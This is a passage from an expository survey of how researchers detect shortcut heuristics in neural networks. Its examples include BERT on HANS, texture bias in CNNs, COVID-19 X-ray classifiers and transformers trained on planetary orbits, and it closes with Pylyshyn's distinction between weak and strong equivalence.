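When models compared lengths such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, their errors suggested that they used two crude cues, one from the numerals and one from the units. Sasaki and colleagues looked for these cues inside the models by training a method to find the parts of the activity that corresponded to the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units. They then replaced each part with its counterpart from another problem and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted.

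In every layer that Sasaki and colleagues reported, these replacements controlled the answer more reliably than replacements based on the two lengths converted to a common unit. The replacements based on converted lengths still did better than chance, so the models may also contain some information about those lengths.

This counts against the idea that the models mainly convert both lengths and then compare them, but not against exact computation. For example, 110 is about 92 times as large as 1.2, but a centimetre is 100 times smaller than a metre, so 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m. A model that combined the differences in numerals and units exactly in this way would always be right without converting either length. Sasaki and colleagues used this rule to predict how the answers should change.

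In this study, the case for a heuristic comes mostly from the errors, which were more informative than the internal experiment about whether the procedure was exact. For nearly equal lengths, a linear model given the exact sizes of the two differences accounted for only 6% of the variation in one model's preferences, while the two crude cues accounted for 76%.

Sasaki and colleagues examined answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a related model that writes out its reasoning. The model often converted the units correctly, but on easy comparisons it sometimes used a heuristic, writing only that one quantity was much larger.

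### When a model fails in one format but not another

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether failure in one format means the model lacks the circuit for the task. They gave three Llama models the same problems as plain symbols, Python code and word problems. The format made a large difference to multiplication accuracy on 2,520 problems.

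| Model | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

A researcher who tested Llama-3.2-1B only with symbols would have greatly underestimated its ability to multiply.

Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons by importance in each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. They then took problems that Llama-3-8B had solved as code or as word problems but got wrong as symbols, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. When the shared neurons were those in roughly the top 50 per layer in every format, copying their activations corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen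 neurons corrected almost none.

The shared neurons also tended to keep their roles. For addition, 53.9% of those the researchers could classify had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For subtraction, 23.5% did, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

The model therefore had the necessary neurons even when it failed with symbols, since it used the same ones successfully in other formats. It is less clear whether the failed runs had done any of the arithmetic correctly. Naganna and colleagues copied activations from layer 16 onward, but by layer 19 a probe could already read the answer more than half the time, so some of the copied activations may have carried the finished answer into the failed run. Copying only layers 16 to 18 would be a stricter test of whether the later layers could complete the calculation.

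The fault must originate earlier in the network, because these neurons respond differently only when their inputs differ. The attention heads, which bring the numbers to the last position, may do this less well for symbols than for code. Naganna and colleagues left the study of these heads for future work.

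## Test sets that separate a shortcut from the intended rule

Researchers who study image and text classifiers often test for shortcuts using only inputs and outputs, which takes less work than tracing a circuit and doesn't require access to the network's activations. They look for a cue that agrees with the right answer throughout the training data, build new cases in which the two disagree, and check whether the system follows the cue or gives the right answer.

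Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the objects to other places, because it had learned the location rule.

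Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same source, but fails on out-of-distribution inputs. A shortcut is therefore a heuristic that happens to fit the training data. The network could not have learned from the star and moon pictures that people wanted it to use shape.

Animals also learn unintended cues. Geirhos and colleagues retell an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze using subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer navigate the maze once the experimenters controlled for odour.

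### Sentences that reuse the same words

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) applied this method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models were using three heuristics based on shared words. Each heuristic in the table is a special case of the one above it.

| Heuristic | Assumes that a sentence implies | First sentence | Second sentence (does not follow) |
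| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The models had learned the task from MNLI, which has 392,702 labelled sentence pairs. The lexical overlap heuristic gives the right answer for 2,158 of these pairs and the wrong answer for 261, so a model that got all 261 wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of accuracy.

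McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the second sentence always reuses words from the first. The second sentence follows from the first in half of the pairs. The table shows the results for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test.

| Heuristic | Pairs where it gives the right answer | Pairs where it gives the wrong answer |
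| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% on every group of pairs. On the pairs where the heuristics fail, three other models mostly did worse than BERT, and none scored above 11% on any of the three groups. People recruited online averaged 76% on a sample of HANS. They did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), so these heuristics probably did not cause their mistakes.

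On HANS, a model that answered "follows" to any unfamiliar kind of sentence would produce the same pattern as one that relied on shared words, because the second sentence in every pair uses only words from the first. A control could use the same vocabulary but include a word in the second sentence that is not in the first, such as "The doctor paid the actor" followed by "The doctor paid the lawyer". A model that answers "follows" by default would still accept this pair, but the overlap heuristic gives no reason to accept it.

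BERT also did not apply the overlap rule to every sentence pair. It scored 0% when the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". But it scored 39% on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", and 50% on clauses that began with words like "if" or "unless". Something besides shared words must have influenced those answers, so BERT seems to have combined the heuristic with some knowledge of sentence structure.

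### One hundred copies of the same model

If BERT failed because of its design, every copy should fail the same way. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies on MNLI. All started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. They scored between 5% and 55% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, and between 0% and 66% on the pairs with subject and object swapped. The ordinary test could not have revealed these differences. If it contains conflicting pairs in the same proportion as the training data, the overlap heuristic would give the wrong answer on only about seven of its 9,815 pairs.

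*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) calls the more successful copies "generalizing" and the rest "heuristic". It cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of weight settings where a network makes few errors on the training task. This suggests that the two groups learned different solutions. But "generalizing" overstates how well the more successful copies did, since even the best one scored barely above chance on the conflicting pairs as a whole.

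D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. If those models behave differently on other data, the choice between them is arbitrary. The researchers tested systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records by changing details such as the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. In every application, models that scored similarly on ordinary test data gave different results on harder tests.

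A failure is structural when the training data favour the wrong rule. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions in the photographs used to train one cancer detector. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment and improved predictions, so the most accurate model for those photographs would have used them. Training another copy of the model on the same photographs would not solve the problem.

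D'Amour and colleagues suggest that identically trained models should share their defects if the failure is structural and have different defects if the training is underspecified. But models can also share a defect when the failure isn't structural. No copy of BERT got more than 4% of the conflicting passive sentences right, although MNLI does not reward that mistake. All the copies started from the same weights, which may have made them prone to the same error.

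### Preference or incapacity?

If the training data barely distinguish two rules and a model follows the unintended one, the model is biased toward that rule. But a model that could not represent the intended rule would fail in the same way, so we need further evidence that the model could have learned the intended rule.

There is some evidence that BERT can learn the distinctions HANS tests. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored 100%, to the nearest percentage point, on all six parts of HANS. This shows that the same architecture can learn to pass the test, but not that the original model already had the ability to.

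BERT might also have memorised the sentence patterns, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the training with some patterns left out. Accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects rose from 0% to 100% even when the added training pairs included no swaps. This is good evidence that BERT had learned something more general than a list of patterns.

The passive sentences gave the opposite result. The added pairs included passives whose second sentence did not follow from the first, but none whose second sentence did. After this training, BERT's accuracy on passives whose second sentence did follow fell from 100% to 0%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to answer "does not follow" for every passive. The extra training had weakened one shortcut and created another, which only a test with both kinds of passive could detect.

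These results are now mainly of historical interest. BERT is tiny by current standards, and researchers had to train it on MNLI before it could do the task. The leading language models of late 2026 have learned from far more text and can answer such questions from an ordinary instruction, so BERT's scores don't predict theirs. Sentences this simple should give them little trouble, but HANS and the code that generates it have been public since 2019 and may be in the training text of newer models. Finding out which rule a current model follows would therefore require new sentence patterns.

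### X-rays that revealed their source

In 2020, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what such networks learn. The 408 COVID-positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources separated the classes perfectly.

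The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. They may have used a shortcut, or the Spanish images may have been harder, because images chosen for publication probably show clearer signs of disease than those of typical patients. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, and it also appeared in simpler networks.

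They then tested particular cues. X-rays carry a small marker that identifies the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the two sources. Giving an image the marker style more common among COVID-19 patients raised the predicted odds of disease, and giving it the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

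The networks may also have detected the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second type of network to make healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 X-rays. It changed the markers and image borders, but also made the lungs more opaque, as the disease does. They conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their detectors' performance. That is plausible, but the drop in Spain does not directly measure how much those signs contributed. A detector that combined a real sign with a marker could fail at a new hospital because the marker was misleading, even if it had registered the sign correctly.

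The failure was probably structural, as D'Amour and colleagues define the term. Someone with COVID-19 can have a normal-looking X-ray, so a rule based on the image's source would be more accurate on those data than one based on the lungs. The networks would therefore score higher on an ordinary test by using the shortcut.

Testing in another hospital is better but not enough, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. If either is related to COVID-19 status in both collections, a detector could use it and pass the external test.

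*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes later work that checked the data sets themselves, using classifiers that each detect one type of shortcut. Image sharpness and contrast could separate the classes in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The curated collections could still contain other shortcuts, such as markers or body position. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why, according to one review, few of the many COVID-19 models were fit for clinical use.

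### A cat with an elephant's skin

Conflict tests can also mislead researchers. A well-known example tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across an entire image. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed the images to people and to CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

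Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard CNN, chose it 22.1% of the time. The researchers then trained the same architecture on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. The retrained network chose the shape 81% of the time, so the earlier preference for texture was not due to an inability to use shape.

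Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three objections to the experiment. The supposed textures also contained colours and pieces of shape. The textures covered the background as well as the object, which favoured texture in a network that combines evidence from the whole image. People answered by clicking icons that showed each object's outline, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

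Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid for global shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

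| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape removed most of the standard ResNet-50's accuracy, but smoothing texture removed only a fifth. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

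The results of the two experiments may be compatible. Suppose a network gives texture two points and shape one. Shown a cat with an elephant's skin, it gives "elephant" two points and "cat" one, so it always chooses the texture. Shown a cat with all texture removed, it gives "cat" one point and every other animal none, so it is still always right. The network would show a total preference for texture in the conflict test, even though the suppression test would show that it can classify correctly without texture.

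The suppression test also removed more shape than texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, their filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. This imbalance could explain some of the difference between 79.5% and 27.6%. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse even a network that does not rely on shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods leave some of each feature behind and can introduce artefacts.

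Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes, such as the bottles in an image filled with bottles, so their definition could cover some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape. Both experiments are compatible with a network that depends heavily on small patches and less on the overall outline.

They also agree that the network's design alone does not determine which cues it uses. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied much more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images than when trained on ordinary photographs. Fields and residential areas often differ in their surface patterns, so texture may be part of the intended rule for classifying these images.

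### Do two systems fail on the same images?

A conflict test checks for one cue that the experimenter chose in advance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency, a measure that doesn't require choosing a cue. It measures how often two systems are both right or both wrong on the same item, compared with how often this would happen by chance given their accuracies.

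If the systems have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share of items on which both are right or both are wrong is

c(exp) = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

With c(obs) for the share actually observed, error consistency is

κ = [c(obs) − c(exp)] / [1 − c(exp)]

Suppose two systems each get 80 of 100 images right. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If both are wrong on the same 12 images, both are right on 72, so the observed agreement is 0.84 and κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. If both are wrong on only four, the observed agreement is 0.68 and κ is 0.

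On the images with conflicting shape and texture, the average κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, made errors much more like those of ResNet-50, an ordinary CNN (κ = 0.711), than like a person's (κ = 0.066).

Geirhos and colleagues say that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy, since weakly equivalent systems also make the same errors. For example, any two of the BERT copies gave the same answer on the ordinary test 93.1% of the time on average. At accuracies of about 84%, that implies a κ of at least 0.74, yet some copies followed the overlap heuristic far more than others. The copies shared errors on test pairs that were difficult or arguably mislabelled, and so hard for every copy.

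Two observers can also use the same strategy without making similar errors. Two people who both use the school method for addition, and make only random slips on equally difficult sums, would have a κ of about 0. A low κ is therefore evidence of different strategies only if the errors are systematic. The κ between two people is a useful baseline because it shows how much agreement to expect between observers who presumably recognise objects in similar ways.

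### When the images become harder to recognise

Error consistency also depends on how difficult the images are. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared people with 31 models on images distorted by blur, noise, low contrast and other changes. The models were CNNs, vision transformers (transformers that classify images) and vision-language models trained on images with text.

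A given amount of blur is not directly comparable with a given amount of noise, so Xu and colleagues ranked distortions by their effect on people. They converted each accuracy *a* to its logit, ln[a/(1 − a)], which spreads out values close to 100%. The score for a distortion is

Δ = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) / (standard deviation without)

For example, suppose people recognise 90% of undistorted images (a logit of 2.20), with a standard deviation of 0.3. A distortion that reduces accuracy to 70% (a logit of 0.85) would score −4.5. Xu and colleagues used these scores to sort the distortions into four groups: little or no effect, moderate, severe, and so extreme that people could only guess.

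They compared the models using error consistency and a second measure, which checks whether two systems give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. Under moderate distortion, CNNs and vision-language models matched people's errors more closely than vision transformers did. Under severe distortion, vision transformers and vision-language models matched people's errors about equally well, and both did so more closely than CNNs. No model agreed with people as much as people agreed with one another.

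CNNs and people match well under moderate distortion, but they could still be using different cues. Xu and colleagues point out that shape and texture usually go together, so when both are still partly visible, a system that relies on shape and one that relies on texture can do well or badly on the same images. Severe distortion is a better test because it can destroy one cue and leave the other. Under heavy blur or noise, the error consistency between CNNs and people fell almost to zero.

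The most distorted images are also uninformative, because people can only guess at them and no longer agree with one another. A model's failure to match people on these images shows nothing about its strategy, so Xu and colleagues excluded them.

Their results are less clear about why the types of model differ. Most of the CNNs and vision transformers were trained on ImageNet, but the vision-language models were trained on much larger collections that included text. The vision-language models' closer match to people could come from the text, the amount of data or the network design, and Xu and colleagues leave open how much of the difference between types of model comes from training. Each distortion condition also had only four human participants. Still, the choice of images clearly matters, because a study that used only moderate distortions would have ranked CNNs as more humanlike than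 vision transformers, and one that used only severe distortions would have found the opposite.

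## Retraining on a new task: did a model of planetary orbits learn Newton's law?

Conflict tests show which rule a network follows on the task it has learned. Researchers can also fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on a few examples of a new task that depends on the same underlying facts, then look at how it answers other examples. Many different rules fit the few training examples, so these answers partly reflect which rules the network already tended towards, a tendency called its inductive bias.

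Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used this method to study planetary orbits. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the sun's mass, r the distance between them and G a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits well has also learned this law.

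### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

The model was a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. It received the planets' positions as tokens, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 bins. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

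The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength and direction of the sun's pull on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force poorly at the other points. In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, they fine-tuned it to predict only the strength of the force. They applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the data, to five samples of its predictions.

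| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
| --- | --- |
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

For comparison, Vafa and colleagues built an "oracle" that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar labelled cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. They concluded that the network behaves as if it had separate heuristics for different tasks and constructs a different law for each sample.

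The network evidently did not follow Newton's law, but the formulas in the table don't show that it switched from one law to another. Each sample was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the predictions all came from the same fine-tuned network. If the network had followed one short formula, the search should have found roughly the same formula each time. The variation more likely means that no short formula fitted well. Planets in the simulation had at most a thousandth of our sun's mass, so the formula for sample 2 is practically constant, while the one for sample 3 changes wildly between planets of almost equal mass.

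### Do inputs in the same state get the same answer?

For simpler systems, Vafa and colleagues defined two measures of whether a network's answers depend on the true state. In one system, something moves left, moves right or stays put along a row of positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares this to a frog jumping between lily pads. The network reads only the list of moves, and the state is the frog's current pad.

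The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on some labelled examples and record its answers to other inputs. They repeat this with many sets of labels. The measure called "respecting state" is the share of input pairs with the same state that get the same answer. "Distinguishing state" is the share of input pairs with different states that get different answers.

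Suppose the frog starts on pad 1 and there are four inputs:

- A: right (pad 2)
- B: right, right, left (pad 2)
- C: right, right (pad 3)
- D: right, right, stay (pad 3)

There are four ways to label pads 2 and 3, so an experimenter fine-tunes the network four times, each time showing it the labels of A and C. The table gives the four answers to each input in order.

| Network | A | B | C | D | Respects state | Distinguishes state |
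| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracks the pad | 0011 | 0011 | 0101 | 0101 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reads only the first two moves | 0011 | 0101 | 0101 | 0101 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Always answers 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 1 | 0 |

The network that tracks the pad scores 0.5 on the second measure because two randomly labeled pads share a label half the time. The second measure is necessary because the network that always answers 0 respects state perfectly. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 means the answers carry no information about the state.

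With five pads, a transformer that always predicted legal moves scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An older recurrent network scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did better with fewer pads.

In the board game Othello, the state is the arrangement of tiles on the board. A transformer that predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained transformer fine-tuned in the same way scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained transformer was more likely to give two different boards the same answer if they allowed the same next moves, which suggests that it grouped boards by their legal moves.

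However, the trained network had learned something about the boards that these scores don't measure. In a separate test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both transformers to predict which colour had more tiles. The trained one was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. *MetaOthello* (2026) likewise found board representations inside transformers that worked interchangeably for games with different rules.

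### What a failed fine-tune can miss

In the orbit experiment, the oracle had an advantage over the network. The force depends on the planet's mass, m₁, which the oracle received directly. The network could learn little about m₁ from the positions, because a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit and the simulation left out the pull between planets. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion reveals those masses. For that network, the search still returned an incorrect law, m₁/exp(r), so the missing masses don't explain the whole failure.

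Mass also doesn't explain the errors for our own solar system, because the researchers scaled the forces so that the strongest pull on each planet was 1. The force on Jupiter always points towards the sun, and its scaled strength stays between about 0.82 and 1 because the orbit is nearly circular. A network could get this almost right by predicting a constant pull towards the sun, without having learned that the force falls with the square of the distance.

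Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated this experiment and found a correlation of about −0.9 between the fine-tuned network's predictions for Jupiter and the true forces, meaning the network predicted that Jupiter is pushed away from the sun. An error this basic is poor evidence about whether the original network knew Newton's law in particular.

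Internò and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had damaged what the network had learned. They left the original network unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its internal activity. Across 50 unfamiliar test sets, the probe's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a probe that used only the raw positions and 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had also weakened the network's internal signals for speed and distance from the sun.

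They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That could explain the failure on our solar system, but the model also failed in the larger experiment by Vafa and colleagues, which included stars of many masses. The probe seems to have learned from more varied systems than the fine-tuned network did, so the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 may be partly due to this difference in data.

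As with the carry probes, the network may not use the information that the force probe found. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained networks to predict the next state of several physical systems. In an orbit simulation, a probe recovered the planet's energy fairly well (R² = 0.80). But when they replaced the network's internal energy signal with one from another orbit, its prediction did not change in line with the new energy. Even with untrained networks, Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, could construct formulas from the networks' activity that had a correlation of up to 0.908 with a pendulum's energy. An untrained copy of the orbit network would therefore be a stricter control than raw positions.

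Chance can also affect how well a network adapts to a new task. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 transformers on geometric relations between cities, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The networks did almost equally well on their original tasks, but after fine-tuning on a new task, their best accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the cities' true coordinates raised accuracy from 17% to 90%. A network can therefore predict well on its original task and still have an internal map that helps little with a new one.

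A network may fail to adapt to new data even when it has learned a good map. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, found that fine-tuning on some tasks prevented a network from fitting new cities into the map it had already learned.

### Training a network to fit ellipses or compute forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the orbit network trained by Vafa and colleagues represented positions inaccurately. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random code, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. After training, a linear readout of the codes accounted for only 86% of the variation in the coordinates. A network that represents distances inaccurately will have difficulty computing a force that depends on distance.

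They then trained new transformers on single planets moving around a fixed sun, and identified three training choices that mattered:

1. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens, so that nearby positions had similar inputs from the start.
2. They added random noise to the input positions during training. Without it, small errors grew as the network fed its own predictions back in, and the simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew away.
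3. They varied the context length from 2 to 100 positions.

The first two choices made the predictions accurate. The third affected which quantities a linear probe could read from the network's activity. The table shows the share of variation the probe explained.

| Context | Gravitational force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 positions | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 positions | about 90% | 99.8% |

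Between these extremes, longer contexts gradually made the ellipse easier to read and the force harder.

Two positions are enough for a force calculation because Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration, and the last two positions give its approximate velocity. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next = 2 · current − previous + acceleration · Δt²

Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, with Δt = 0.2 as in the study. If its current position is (1, 0) and its previous one was (0.9801, −0.1987), the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) for the next position. The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987). Without the acceleration term, the formula gives (1.0199, 0.1987), which is about 0.04 too far out.

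Two exact positions and the time between them could also determine the ellipse, because every sun in these simulations had the same mass. A short context therefore doesn't rule out the geometric solution, but it makes the force calculation simpler by comparison. When the positions are noisy, a longer context helps because the network can average out the noise. The networks with long contexts predicted the orbits more accurately, even though the force was harder to read from their activity.

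The probe results may be weaker evidence of a force calculation than they seem. By the formula above, the acceleration is roughly a linear combination of the previous, current and next positions, so a probe could recover much of the force from any network that kept the two input positions and predicted the next one well, however it made the prediction. That can't be the whole explanation, since the networks with long contexts also predicted well and had lower force scores. A better test would be to change the internal force signal and check whether the predicted position moves accordingly.

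### An exact solution without forces

A network that fits ellipses would not need to be using a heuristic. For one planet around a fixed sun, the ellipse is exact. To predict where the planet will be at a given time, the network also needs Kepler's equation:

M = E − e · sin E

Here M is an angle that increases at a steady rate, E is an angle that gives the planet's position on the ellipse, and e measures how stretched the ellipse is. The equation contains no force. Vafa and colleagues generated their training orbits by solving this equation and left out any pull between the planets, so a network could in principle have reproduced all their data exactly without representing a force.

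Such a network would still have enough information to calculate the planet's acceleration, which is 4π²a³/(T²r²) at distance *r* from the star, for an elliptical orbit of half-length *a* and period *T*. But it would have to learn this conversion during fine-tuning, and it would also need the planet's mass to get the force.

The oracle assumes a Newtonian description of the state. In the orbit version of their test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small data sets in which the answers were linear functions of that state. If the network instead stored the ellipse and the planet's place on it, the answers would usually be nonlinear in those variables. The network might then extrapolate differently from the oracle and get a low score, even though it described the orbit exactly. This objection doesn't apply to the lily pad and Othello scores, which depend only on whether two inputs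 have the same state.

Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that the earlier network had learned Kepler's description. This is possible, but the evidence for ellipses comes from the newer networks, which received continuous coordinates and trained on noisy positions. The earlier network had a poor map of space, so it may have relied on heuristics. The wrong forces it predicted can't distinguish these possibilities, because neither a heuristic nor an ellipse would directly supply the right force.

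Whether the ellipse counts as exact also depends on the range of problems. It is exact for a single planet around a fixed sun, but only approximate when several planets pull on one another. Newton's law covers both cases, though a network that had learned only the sun's pull would need to add the other planets' pull to handle the second.

Suddenly speeding up a simulated planet would help distinguish the two methods. If a planet on a circular orbit speeds up by 10%, its new orbit is an ellipse with a period about 42% longer. Given two positions on the new orbit, a network that computes the force from the last two positions should predict the next one correctly. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions should keep making errors until the positions from the old orbit have dropped out of its context.

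## What inputs and outputs cannot settle

Giving a planet a sudden push can show whether a network fits ellipses or computes forces, because the two methods then predict different positions. But some pairs of procedures give the same answer to every question an experimenter can ask. Errors can't distinguish them, so the experimenter needs other evidence, such as how strongly the system favours each answer, how long it takes or what happens inside it.

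### Same answers, different algorithms

In 1984 Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weakly equivalent systems, which produce the same outputs from the same inputs, from strongly equivalent ones, which also use the same algorithm. He required strongly equivalent systems to build the algorithm from the same basic operations, which he called the functional architecture. Two programs might both add column by column, but if one looks up 7 + 6 in a table and the other counts up six from 7, their basic operations differ.

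Richardson and colleagues relate weak and strong equivalence to the levels of description that the vision scientist David Marr proposed. Weak equivalence is agreement at the computational level, which specifies what a system computes, and strong equivalence is agreement at the algorithmic level, which specifies how it computes it. Two systems can agree at both levels and still differ physically, like two makes of computer running the same program.

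Suppose one program adds any two numbers from 0 to 99 column by column, and another stores all 10,000 sums and looks up the answer. A tester who tried every sum would still not know which program was which, because both are exact on this range. Their outputs would differ only on larger numbers, for which the table has no entry.

Errors help distinguish candidate algorithms if the candidates make different errors. Suppose a program answers 82 to 47 + 36. If it adds in columns and has stored 7 + 6 as 12, it will also answer 82 to 57 + 26, and it will fail on all 199 sums with a 7 above a 6 in either column. If it looks up whole sums and only the entry for 47 + 36 is wrong, it will get 57 + 26 right. But a table with the same 199 wrong answers would match the column adder on every sum. The tester can consider that table unlikely, since it needs 199 faults to produce the same errors as one fault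 in the column adder, but no answer can rule it out.

Memory limits can rule out a complete lookup table for longer sums. A table for two 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, far more than any computer can hold.

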